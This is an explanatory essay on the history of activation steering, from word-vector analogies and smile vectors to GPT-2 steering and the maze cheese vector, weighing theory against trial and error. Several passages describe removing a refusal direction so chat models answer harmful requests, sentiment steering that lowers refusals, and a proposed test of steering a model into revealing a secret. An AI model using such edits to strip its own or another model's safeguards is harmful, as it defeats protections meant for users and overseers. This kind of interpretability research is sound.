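# Whether theory or trial and error drove advances in activation steering

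## What activation steering is, and how to tell theory from trial and error

Activation steering changes a neural network's behavior by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing the weights it learned in training. In the simplest version, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the network's internal state at a chosen point. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, tried this on several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-2. GPT-2 originally completed "I hate you because" with an insult. When the researchers added a vector computed from the prompts "Love" and "Hate", it completed the same sentence with a declaration of love.

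Most work on steering language models this way dates from 2023 or later. Researchers have since averaged vectors over many examples, learned to remove a direction as well as add one, and automated the extraction of vectors for character traits. It is less clear whether they first learned something general about how networks represent concepts and derived better methods from it, or tried easy edits, kept the ones that worked and found the explanations later. The answer matters for interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, because a field that advances only by trial and error has less knowledge to apply to new models.

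### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token position it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that processes text in a stack of layers. The model first looks up a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each token. Every layer then changes that vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector that was already there:

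x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_new = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. In work on steering, it is usually the residual stream at one layer and one token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the sum of a token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, each of these vectors is 1,600 numbers long. The model has 48 layers, so ten tokens produce 480 such vectors, and anyone steering the model must choose which to edit.

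Layers pass information through the residual stream, and what one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. A vector added from outside can therefore reach later layers the same way the model's own signals do. This makes steering look natural in hindsight, but Elhage and colleagues were trying to reverse-engineer toy transformers with at most two layers and did not propose it.

### Adding a direction and removing one

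Write h for an activation, v for a steering vector and α for the coefficient, the number that sets the strength of the edit. Addition is then

h′ = h + αv

Researchers usually compute v as a difference in means: the average activation on examples with some property, minus the average on examples without it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used addition to make chat models refuse harmless requests. To stop the models from refusing harmful ones, they used a second operation, directional ablation. It removes from an activation its component along one direction:

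h′ = h − (h·u)u

Here u is the direction of v, rescaled to length one, and the dot product h·u measures how far h extends along it.

An example with two numbers instead of 1,600 shows the difference. Suppose activations average (3, 1) on examples with the property and (1, 1) on examples without it. The difference in means is v = (2, 0), and u = (1, 0). Two inputs with activations (1, 4) and (5, 2) then change as follows.

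| Activation h | After addition with α = 1 | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | (3, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (5, 2) | (7, 2) | (0, 2) |

Addition shifts every input's activation by the same amount, so the two activations stay as far apart as before. Removal sets the first number to 0, whether it was 1 or 5, so that number no longer distinguishes the two inputs in later layers. Adding with a negative coefficient is therefore different from removal. With α = −1, the two activations become (−1, 4) and (3, 2). Removal also does not turn an example with the property into a typical example without it, because examples without the property average 1 on the first number, not 0.

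Equal shifts in activations may not produce equal shifts in behaviour, because the layers after the edit are not linear. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a fixed vector's effect on the output depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows. The formulas also don't specify where to apply them. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at one layer and at all token positions, but removed it at every layer. Turner and colleagues added theirs at one layer and only at some positions.

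### A guiding picture and a predictive theory

Researchers usually expect such edits to work because of the linear representation hypothesis. Informally, this is the claim that models represent many concepts as directions in activation space, so that an activation extends further along the direction for "sadness" when the text is sadder. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) conclude from this, in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, that one can push any activation towards a concept by adding the right vector.

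In the strong form of the hypothesis, all the features that a network uses are directions, and in the weak form some of them are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to the strong form. For instance, some language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday then points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector can stand for "one day later". No number of such cases can refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply, as the survey puts it in parody, that the feature in question "wasn't one of the *some* features".

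Researchers disagree even about the counterexamples. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that circles can arise when a network compresses and reconstructs features that are each one-dimensional and linear. It adds that the field has not agreed on how to formulate the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) denies that the hypothesis is a single claim. Formal versions have appeared since 2023, but the proofs behind the best-known ones cover only a model's last layer.

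Because of this looseness, it helps to distinguish a guiding picture from a predictive theory. A guiding picture suggests what to try, such as computing a difference, adding it and looking at the output. If nothing happens, the researcher can blame the choice of examples or the layer, or decide that this concept was not one of the linear ones, and still keep the picture. A predictive theory rules out some results in advance. A researcher can use it to predict which behaviours a vector will fail to change, or at what coefficient the text will become incoherent, and the experiment can show that the prediction was wrong.

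Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists several properties that a direction might have beyond correlating with a concept, which could form the basis of a theory. If the same direction represents the concept in every context, one vector should steer all prompts. If distance along the direction encodes strength, raising the coefficient should raise the effect smoothly. If the directions for different concepts are at right angles, steering one concept should leave the others alone. Each of these predictions can fail, and the last one has. Braun cites a 2023 finding that steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. He concludes that the full set of claims is almost certainly false for transformer language models, but that partial success is often enough for steering.

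A guiding idea can still be useful. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Simple classifiers that looked for a direction separating black pieces from white ones in the model's activations were right only 62 to 75% of the time. When researchers looked instead for a direction separating "my" pieces from "your" pieces, accuracy reached 99%. Anyone who believed that the model represented the board with directions had a reason to try a second description, and doing so led to a real discovery about the model. But because they were free to redescribe the board, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the belief.

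### Four questions and the evidence for each

Whether "theory" drove a method is too coarse a thing to ask, since a theory can contribute at one stage and be absent at another. Four narrower questions can be put to each method:

1. Did a theory suggest it?
2. Did the theory forecast its result?
3. Did the theory fix its design choices, such as the layer and the coefficient?
4. Or did the theory only explain the result afterwards?

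The obvious evidence for where an idea came from is the motive its inventors state, though some statements are better evidence than others. If the inventors credit a specific earlier technique that uses the same mathematical step, a reader can check the connection. A sentence in an introduction saying that models represent concepts linearly is much weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues sorted papers by how they use this hypothesis. Nearly forty take it as a working assumption to justify their methods, six report counterexamples, and one investigates the conditions under which it holds. Lee and colleagues warn that citing results about other layers or other concepts can create an illusion of theoretical justification.

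Forecasts are most useful when people write them down before they know the result. The best example is *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, by Alexander Turner, who posts as TurnTrout. His team had been studying a network that steers a mouse towards cheese in a maze, and had recorded their own predictions during the project to guard against hindsight. Before publishing the findings in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner invited readers to assign probabilities to a list of outcomes. He also promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive, reasoning that researchers are less likely to share null results and that, as a result, the methods in a paper never look surprising.

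The replies show that readers with a shared picture of the network could still make very different predictions. One question was whether editing the activations by hand could send the mouse to a range of chosen places in the maze. One reader gave a 75% chance that this was impossible, while another, who answered a slightly looser wording, gave 7%. Two informed people would probably not have differed so much if there had been an accepted theory of such networks.

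The clearest evidence of whether a method came from theory or trial and error is in its design choices, because a methods section has to state how the researchers arrived at each setting. They may have derived it from an argument, or run a sweep, which means trying many values and keeping the best. Turner and colleagues chose both the layer and the coefficient by tuning. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate vector for every layer at each of several token positions, tested them all, and kept the most effective. A model with 32 layers and five such positions would have 160 candidates. Practice has changed little since. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert (2026) writes that the choice of layer often rests on careful experiments and that nobody has firmly established how far one can raise the coefficient. *When is Your LLM Steerable?*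 (2026) offers a way to predict whether an edit will succeed, and presents it as a way to speed up the search for the right strength.

A method may draw on theory even if some of its settings come from a sweep. A good theory may leave a constant to be measured by experiment, as many theories in physics do. But if the layer, the position and the coefficient were all found by search, theory contributed at most the form of the edit.

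Publication dates help show whether an argument prompted a method or explained it afterward. An argument that appeared after a method cannot have prompted it unless it circulated privately, but one that appeared earlier did not necessarily prompt it. The additive account of the residual stream was in print in December 2021, well before activation addition, but that alone does not show that anyone derived the method from the account. Lee and colleagues count two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, 11 in 2023 and 447 in 2025, so most explicit appeals to it came after the basic steering methods were in use. The counts cover only the phrase, and the idea is older.

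### A trial run: mean-centring

The method of Jorgensen and colleagues shows how the four answers can diverge. They wanted to steer with a single set of examples, such as fantasy stories, in cases where no obvious opposite exists to subtract. The plain average of the activations on those stories makes a poor steering vector. Activations in language models do not scatter evenly around zero but sit off to one side, and the average includes that shared offset. The authors model each activation as

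x = αf + b + noise

where f is the direction for the behaviour, b is the offset common to all text, and α is how strongly the behaviour is present. Averaging over many stories cancels the noise and leaves a multiple of f plus b. The average over a sample of general training text is roughly b. Subtracting one from the other leaves the wanted direction.

The idea and formula for this method came from a geometric argument, and much of the rest came from search. The authors were inspired by a 2018 technique that improved word vectors by subtracting their mean, and the subtraction follows directly from their algebra. The argument also implied that the uncorrected average would do worse, and on the whole it did. At layer 15 of the model GPT-J, accuracy over six small tasks was 29.2% with the plain average and 45.7% with the corrected one. But the correction did not help at every layer. The authors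 conjectured that it would help most in models where the offset is most pronounced, but differences in the offset between layers did not appear to predict which layers gained most. For their toxicity experiments, they found the remaining settings by a sweep.

### Why the earliest records count for more

Most of this evidence comes from papers, and authors tidy up the history of their work by arranging the motive, method and finding so that each leads to the next. The paper by Turner and colleagues opens with an "elicitation overhang", the conjecture that models have abilities that prompts fail to draw out, and presents steering as a way to reach them. The forum post *actadd steering language models without optimization* describes the same paper as a write-up of the authors' earlier GPT-2 work, "adding a few systematic tests". The experiments came before the paper, and the motive it gives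 may or may not be the one that prompted them.

Small phrases can also make a result look as if theory predicted it. Turner and colleagues write that edits to the middle layers worked best, "as expected from past work", but that past work consisted of earlier steering experiments. In the paper's own sweep on GPT-2 XL, the vector for the topic of weddings was most effective at layer 6 of 48, nearer the beginning than the middle.

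Later authors make the history look even tidier. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), an overview of ways to adapt language models, credits a 2023 paper by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark with the "theoretical grounding" for activation addition. Marks and Tegmark posted that paper in October 2023, two months after the activation addition paper, so their results may support the method but cannot have inspired it.

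For these reasons, a blog post, footnote or comment written at the time of the work deserves more weight than a paper's polished introduction as evidence of why researchers tried something and whether the result surprised them, even though the paper usually has better experiments. These records are incomplete, and where nobody wrote down a forecast, we don't know whether theory would have predicted the result. A missing forecast should not count as a failed prediction.

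## Before 2023: directions found in word embeddings, image models and GPT-2

Researchers had been adding and subtracting learned vectors for about ten years before anyone steered GPT-2 with "Love" minus "Hate". They started with vectors for single words, then moved to image generators and, in 2022, to GPT-2.

### Word-vector arithmetic

A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues examined the word vectors inside a small network trained on text and found that they could solve analogies by arithmetic:

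king − man + woman ≈ queen

Researchers answered "man is to woman as king is to what?" by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman". They then looked for the word whose vector pointed in the closest direction to the result, excluding the three words in the question.

Psychologists already had a theory that used this formula. Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed in 1973 that concepts are points in a space and relations are the differences between them, so that people solve an analogy by completing a parallelogram (*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, 2026). But their theory was about human reasoning and gave no reason to expect that a network trained on text would arrange words the same way. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), in which Mikolov's team introduced word2vec,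 reports the regularity with the words "somewhat surprisingly".

The team then made the regularity a goal, writing a large set of analogy questions and designing new architectures to score well on it. Word2vec learns from which words occur near each other, and its training objective does not include analogies. But its designers were looking for models that could solve them, so its linear structure is partly a result of selection.

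### Explanations after the fact

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed with a few lines of algebra what the procedure does. If all vectors have length one, the winning word x is the one that maximises

cos(x, king) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman)

where cos measures how similar two vectors are in direction. The method looks for a word that resembles "king" and "woman" and does not resemble "man". Levy and Goldberg then tried it on vectors that no network had learned. Each number in these vectors recorded how much more often than chance a word occurs next to some other word. On the questions from Mikolov's team, the count vectors gave 45% correct answers and word2vec gave 63%. Much of the regularity was therefore already in the statistics of the text, and the network preserved it.

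The formula also explained some errors. Given "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the method answered "Mosul" instead of "Iraq". In word2vec, Mosul's similarity to Baghdad is 0.76 and Iraq's is 0.63, and this gap outweighs Iraq's slightly greater similarity to England. Levy and Goldberg replaced the sum with a product so that no single term could dominate, and accuracy rose to 67% for word2vec and 68% for the count vectors. Their explanation of the scoring procedure led to a better method, but it did not explain why the vectors had this structure.

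They also tested the parallelogram more directly by checking only whether the two differences point the same way. Word2vec's accuracy on the same questions fell to 14.5%. Much of the original success had come from the answer already being close to a word in the question, as "queen" is to "king". Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, describe the parallelism as real but weak, because differences for the same relation tend to be closer to perpendicular than to parallel but still line up better than differences between unmatched words.

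Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, tried to derive the structure from a model of how text arises. In their model a hidden topic vector c drifts slowly, and the chance of producing word w at any moment is proportional to exp(c·v_w), where v_w is the word's vector. If word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, it follows that

v_w·v_x / d ≈ log [ p(w, x) / (p(w) p(x)) ]

where d is the number of dimensions and the right side measures how much more often than chance w and x occur together. Now compare how often some word occurs near "king" and near "queen". The ratio is above one for "he", below one for "dress" and about one for "food", and it is roughly the same for "man" and "woman". Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so king − queen has about the same dot product with every word's vector as man − woman does. Two vectors that agree on so many dot products must be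 nearly equal.

The approximation has an average error of 17%, which could in principle hide the right answer. Arora and colleagues proved that the even spread of the vectors makes most of this error cancel, leaving about √(d/n) of it, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of words. With 300 dimensions and their vocabulary of 68,430 words, roughly 1/15 of the error remains.

The theory made a testable prediction that a word's squared vector length should rise with the logarithm of its frequency. In the vectors Arora and colleagues trained, the correlation was 0.75. The theory also gave reasons for several settings in GloVe, a rival to word2vec. According to Arora and colleagues, GloVe's designers had found these settings "by trial and error".

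Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) objected that Arora's model treats the two vectors as equal, which they are not. They offered their own proof, based on paraphrase. In it, the arithmetic works, apart from error terms that they wrote out, when the pair "king" and "woman" occurs in the same contexts as the pair "queen" and "man".

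The proof's error terms were explicit, so Fournier and Dunbar could measure them. In a sample of Wikipedia, only 16% of the word pairs that the proof relies on ever occurred within five words of each other, yet vectors trained on the same text with the same window solved analogies about as well as usual. Where the pairs did occur, millions of other word pairs were typically closer paraphrases than the correct one. This is strong evidence against this explanation, at least for vectors trained with such short windows.

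Twelve years after linear analogies were discovered in word embeddings, *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) still called their theoretical origin "unclear". It reports that the analogies persist even after removing word pairs that exemplify a relation, such as king and queen, from the training text. The paper's own model reproduces this result by giving each word a set of yes-or-no attributes, which together determine how often words occur near each other.

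### Removing a gender direction

Word vectors also absorb stereotypes. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes, so that a neutral word such as "nurse" would be equally far from "he" and "she" while "father" kept its link to "man". They identified the directions that carry gender and removed the neutral words' components along them. With a single direction, this is the formula for directional ablation, applied to a stored table of word vectors instead of a running model.

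In this case the edit followed from the goal. Let g be a unit vector in the gender direction, and suppose that "he" is m + βg and "she" is m − βg, where m is at right angles to g. The squared distances from a word n to the two then differ by 4β(n·g), so they are equal exactly when n has no component along g. The projection removes that component. This argument assumes that gender has a direction, which researchers knew from experiments with analogies. It also guarantees only equal distances to such pairs, so other traces of a stereotype could remain. In 2023, optimal concept erasure provided a stronger guarantee, that no linear classifier can detect the erased concept.

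### Smile vectors

The image generators of the mid-2010s turned a latent vector into a picture, and some also had an encoder that did the reverse. In 2015 Anders Larsen and colleagues found that they could change a face by adding a vector for an attribute to the face's latent vector. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, followed their method to make a "smile vector" by subtracting the average latent vector of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones. This calculation, a difference in means, later became standard for steering language models.

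White ran an online service that added smiles to photographs and removed them, and he noticed that removing a smile also made faces look more masculine. The photographs were the cause. About 53% of the women in the dataset were smiling and about 40% of the men, so men made up 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the unsmiling ones. If the effects of smiling and of gender simply add up, the difference in means is

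smile direction − 0.13 × (male average − female average)

and subtracting it adds some masculinity. White repeated some of the photographs until the groups were balanced, and the side effect disappeared. He could have worked this out in advance from the proportions, and Larsen's team had already warned about correlated labels, but he found the gender bias by looking at the output.

A vector for removing blur also brightened the pictures, apparently because the people who labelled the photographs were more likely to call dark ones blurry. The dataset had no label for brightness, so White could not rebalance it. Instead he blurred copies of a set of photographs with a filter, so that the two sets differed only in blur, and subtracted one set's average from the other's. Contrast pairs in language models follow the same logic, although it is harder to change only one property of a sentence.

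White also used the vectors to classify faces, by taking the dot product of each vector with a face's latent vector. The smile vector from one kind of generator recognised smiles with 87% accuracy, but the one from another kind was only 68% accurate, and nothing in the method predicted this difference. Always guessing "not smiling" would be right about half the time.

Gabriel Goh took the idea further in *Decoding The Thought Vector* in 2017. He reasoned that if some directions have meanings, perhaps every latent vector is a sum of a few meaningful directions from a large set. He used an algorithm to find such a set for a face generator and for a photo-captioning system. Many of the directions made sense, including ones for sunglasses, lighting and "a group of". But one that seemed to represent the number of objects also turned "airplanes" into "knives", and Goh wrote that he did not understand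 why. Combining directions could also fail. When he tried to get a caption about a statue of a man riding a snowboard, the system produced one about a statue of a man riding a horse.

Goh's conjecture was a guiding picture that suggested an experiment, and the experiment mostly worked. He ended by asking why the structure "should even exist in the first place". He asked whether it came from the data or the design of particular networks, or was only an approximation to how networks really represent things. He thought these questions would stay open without a formal theory of deep learning.

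### Steering vectors for GPT-2

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) introduced the term "steering vector" in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They asked whether adding one vector to GPT-2's activations could make it produce a chosen sentence word for word. They used the smallest version, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. For each sentence, they started with a random vector and used gradient descent to adjust it step by step to make the sentence more probable, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

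When Subramani and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 or 7, GPT-2 reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, scoring 99 to 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which 100 is an exact match. The score was 34 when they added it at the input and 7 when they added it just before the final step that produces word probabilities. They suggested that the input layer holds only low-level information, and called the failure at the output "somewhat surprising". They had not derived the best layer from theory, and they justified editing activations at all by citing earlier methods that had done so successfully.

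The search could succeed even if GPT-2 represents nothing as a direction, because a vector with 768 adjustable numbers might simply store the sentence. Subramani and colleagues checked for this with strings of random words. These were harder to recover than real sentences, so recovery must have depended partly on what GPT-2 had learned about language.

Their second experiment is closer to later steering. They found a vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from restaurant and business reviews, and subtracted one average from the other. Multiplying the difference by a coefficient and adding it to another sentence's vector often reversed that sentence's sentiment, about as well as some systems built for the task. The effect did not grow smoothly with the coefficient. "The taste is excellent!" stayed the same at 1.0, became a repetitive string about bitter taste at 1.5, and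 turned into "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.0.

The sentiment direction therefore came from vectors the researchers had optimised to produce sentences. It was still unknown whether subtracting the activations that GPT-2 computes on ordinary text from each other would be enough to give a usable direction.

### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

Researchers could test edits to activations precisely in Othello-GPT, the small model trained on records of Othello games, because the rules determine which moves are legal on any board. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained nonlinear probes to read the position of the pieces from the model's activations. They then adjusted the activations until the probes' output matched a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to fit that board, so the probes had found information that the model used.

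In early 2023 Neel Nanda found a linear description of the board in terms of "my" and "your" pieces, which earlier probes had missed. This allowed a much simpler edit. He added or subtracted the probe's direction for a square, and the model changed its moves as if the piece there had changed sides. Changing two squares at once had a weaker and more fragile effect. The idea that features are directions had given a reason to look for this description, but it did not determine every detail. To get a direction for empty squares, Nanda subtracted half of the "black" direction and half of the "white" one from the "blank" direction. He described this formula as not very principled, but it seemed to work.

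### What a researcher could expect in early 2023

Anyone who knew this work had good reason to try subtracting activations in a large language model, because the same method had worked on word vectors, faces and the optimised vectors for GPT-2. Experience also suggested balancing the examples, trying the middle layers and watching for garbled text at high coefficients.

The word-embedding derivations start from counts of which words occur together, and they concern models that give each word a single vector. An activation in the middle of GPT-2 depends on all the text before it, and no derivation covered what the later layers would do with an edited activation. If steering GPT-2 with "Love" minus "Hate" had produced only gibberish, the result would not have refuted any accepted theory. Turner's team also had no accepted theory that predicted the result when it computed its "cheese vector"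 for the maze network, by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese.

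## Early 2023: the maze experiment and activation addition

Turner's team was trying to find out what goals a trained network has, not to develop a steering method. It chose a network with puzzling behaviour, which Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top right.

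### The cheese vector

The network receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for the mouse's next step. It has 15 convolutional layers, each of which combines only neighbouring parts of the picture. About halfway through, its activations are 32,768 numbers arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16, called channels. Each cell of a grid corresponds roughly to a place in the maze.

To compute the vector, the team put the mouse on its starting square at the bottom left and ran the network twice, once with cheese in the maze and once without. Write A(cheese, start) for the activations with the cheese present and the mouse at the start. Then

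cheese vector = A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start)

As the mouse moved, the team subtracted this same vector at every step:

A′ = A(cheese, current square) − cheese vector

At the starting square, the result is exactly the activations for a maze without cheese, so the mouse must behave as if there were none. On every other square the terms no longer cancel, so the algebra doesn't guarantee a sensible result.

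The team measured the effect at the "decision square", the fork where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the top right. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. When the team added random numbers of similar size instead, the mouse's movements became incoherent, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the cheese vector's effect.

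Turner said he had seen work by others on a "truth vector" and wondered whether a difference in activations would give a "cheese" vector. This was the first editing idea the team tried, on the first network it looked at. The team said it generally ran fast experiments, and asked who cares about a literature review or "some fancy theory" when one can try something interesting immediately. Turner chose the layer by subtracting the vector at each available layer and keeping the one that gave an interesting result.

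### Less motivation or less information?

The team first thought that the vector stood for a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more often, but it did almost nothing. A vector computed in one maze also usually had no effect in another.

Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one particular place, while adding it strengthens a signal that was already strong enough. His hypothesis implied that a vector should work in any maze with cheese in the same place, even if the walls were completely different. The team tried this and it worked, often even when the cheese was up to two squares away in each direction. In its strict form, the hypothesis also implied that the mouse should move exactly as it does in a maze without cheese, which it did only in some mazes.

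The design of the network also pointed to a local effect. Convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring cells, so by the layer in question, cheese in a corner of the picture can affect at most 25 of the 256 cells in each channel, and cheese in the middle about 100. The two runs differ only in the cheese, so the cheese vector must be zero outside a patch around it. Subtracting the vector in a maze with cheese elsewhere therefore edits the wrong patch. Later layers could still have pooled all the patches into one overall signal, but doing this calculation beforehand would have given reason to doubt that vectors transfer freely between mazes. The team did the calculation but used it to interpret a different experiment.

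Grietzer looked through the channels the vector affected and found one, channel 55, with positive activations where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. He and Turner found ten more that tracked the cheese. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* describes a test of these eleven channels in 200 mazes, in which the team replaced their activations with those from another maze. The most likely step at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The team concluded from the 11% that the channels also carry a little other information.

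Turner then guessed that he could move the mouse by setting a single number in channel 55 to a high value at the place where he wanted it to go. In his excitement, he did not write down a forecast before trying it. The change often worked, most reliably in the upper right of the maze.

### A conjecture about language models

Turner thought the result might extend far beyond mazes. His algebraic value-editing conjecture is that similarly simple methods can deeply change a range of a model's safety-relevant properties without retraining it. To make a language model nicer, for example, people would record its activations on prompts that lead to nice replies and on prompts that lead to unkind ones, subtract the unkind activations from the nice ones, and add the resulting "niceness vector" to the model's activations whenever it runs.

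Early in the project he wrote down a 60% probability that such edits could quickly change a language model's values. On 4 March 2023 he lowered it to 35%, because a few other vectors had failed in the maze network. Five days later he raised it to 65%, citing further results and related work he had learned about.

One sceptical member of the team argued that if the conjecture were true, more than one vector should work in the maze. Turner agreed, and decided he would become much more pessimistic if he could not find another within a day. He had already tried and failed in January. This time he used Grietzer's observation that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when the open path reached closer to the corner. He altered a maze so that its path went higher, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. He gave this first attempt a 30% chance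 of working.

Adding the "top-right vector" drew the mouse towards the top-right corner, even in other mazes. Subtracting it did almost nothing, just as adding the cheese vector had little effect. When Turner added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, he got both effects.

Turner also checked whether the cheese vector was a quirk of one network. Langosco's team had trained 15 networks, each with a cheese region of a different size, and Turner had deliberately avoided looking at results from the others. He gave an 80% probability that the method would clearly work on at least 7 of the remaining 14. It worked on all but two. One never went out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to suppress, and the other did so too rarely to give a clear answer.

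In 2024 Turner called the conjecture his "most successful prediction ever". He deserves credit for publishing it in March 2023, two months before his team released its results on GPT-2, and he recalls that many colleagues were incredulous. But he did not derive it from a theory. By his own account, he had minimal evidence, saw the cheese vector work in a few mazes, and immediately thought of language models. The way his probability changed is consistent with this. He had to treat each failure in the maze network as mildly bad news and each success as mildly good news, because he had no theory of which vectors should work that would let him judge whether the failures were relevant to language models.

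Turner gave his 60% to the claim that the edits could quickly change a language model's values, and noted that working "well or deeply or reliably" was another question. The conjecture itself says "deeply", so the first claim could come true without the conjecture being true. A test suggested by the engineer Tristan Hume shows how demanding a deep change could be. Researchers would instruct a model to keep a secret unless it receives a password, check that it does, and then make it reveal the secret by adding an "I can't keep secrets" vector. Turner gave a 65% chance that a competent team could manage this within eight months of research. The first experiments on GPT-2 tried something easier.

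### Activation addition, step by step

The team first called its method algebraic value editing. According to *actadd steering language models without optimization*, "activation addition" later replaced this "more theory-laden" name. To make GPT-2 XL more loving, the method works like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property, here "Love" and "Hate".
2. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
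3. Run the model on each prompt as far as layer 6 and record the activations at every position.
4. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations and multiply the difference by a coefficient, here 5.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as layer 6, add the result to the first few positions, and let the remaining layers finish as usual.

GPT-2 splits "Hate" into two tokens, so the edit to "I hate you because" lines up as follows.

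| Position | User's prompt | Added, times 5 | Subtracted, times 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker | start marker |
| 1 | I | Love | H |
| 2 | hate | (space) | ate |
| 3 | you | | |
| 4 | because | | |

The start marker has the same activations in every prompt, so it cancels out. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "H" is added to those for "I", an unrelated word. Later positions change only indirectly, when attention carries information forward from the first two. Unlike the vectors that earlier researchers had optimised for GPT-2, these vectors need no training, only a run of the model on each prompt.

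The position where a vector is added affects the result. The team added a wedding vector at the front, middle or end of a prompt and generated 100 completions for each position. The completions averaged 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87 wedding words respectively, but those from the end position were often ungrammatical. Turner and colleagues suggest that the model cannot use attention to integrate an edit made at the last position.

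### Is it just another way of prompting?

The team tested whether a vector computed from the word "weddings" simply works like an extra word in the prompt. It compared adding the vector at layer 16 with putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence, using sentences from essays about the wedding industry and the shipping industry. It measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text worse. The table gives the perplexity after each change divided by the unchanged model's perplexity, so numbers below 1 mean better predictions.

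| Sentences | Activation addition | Word in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Unrelated | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The extra word and the vector improved the model's performance on wedding sentences by about the same amount. But the extra word made the model 13% worse on unrelated sentences, while the vector left its performance on them practically unchanged. Turner and colleagues conclude that the vector works at least partly through a different mechanism from the extra word. As they point out, the experiment does not show that steering beats prompting, because someone who wanted text about weddings would not prompt the model with a single stray word.

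The team also tested how much of a vector's effect comes from the words alone. They took the model's initial vectors for "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added their difference at layer 20. The completions were hardly angrier than usual. A difference recorded just before layer 2 had some effect, and a difference recorded at layer 20 had a strong and more reliable effect. The layers in between must therefore add something that matters for steering.

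To check whether any large edit would have the same effect, the team also added a random vector as large as the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at the same place. The completions did not noticeably change. A random vector ten times that size visibly changed the text but left it about as coherent as before. Over dozens of prompts, the anger vector changed the next-token probabilities less than the random vector did, yet it produced angry text, which is good evidence that its direction was responsible. In the maze, by contrast, a random vector had broken the mouse's behaviour. Nobody could explain why random vectors disrupted one network and not the other.

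Many of the early examples are less representative than these tests, because the team showed the best of three completions for most of them and the best of thirty for the opening "Love" example, partly to avoid profanity. Effects were smaller in the paper's larger tests. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the method lowered the OPT model's average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but made its text less fluent.

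### Failures and puzzles

Before releasing the GPT-2 results, Turner asked readers to predict them. Three who answered with numbers put the chance that the method would work in language models for at least one vector at 85%, 90% and 95%. He also asked which vectors the team would report as successes. All three rated "speaking French" the most likely on his list, at 85%, 80% and 95%, ahead of "love" at 80%, 70% and 70%.

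The team got a "Love" vector to work but failed to find a French one after trying for about an hour. When it subtracted "My name is" from "Je m'appelle", GPT-2 XL continued in English with nonsense about a mare called "appelle". A reader then combined 56 additions based on sentences that switch from English to French partway through, and the smallest GPT-2 produced garbled text that looked French. But this model wrote poor French even when given a French prompt and no vector. The original failure could have come from the choice of prompts, from using only one pair, or from the model's weak French. The idea that concepts are directions is compatible with all three explanations, so the failure didn't refute it, but the idea hadn't helped anyone predict the failure either.

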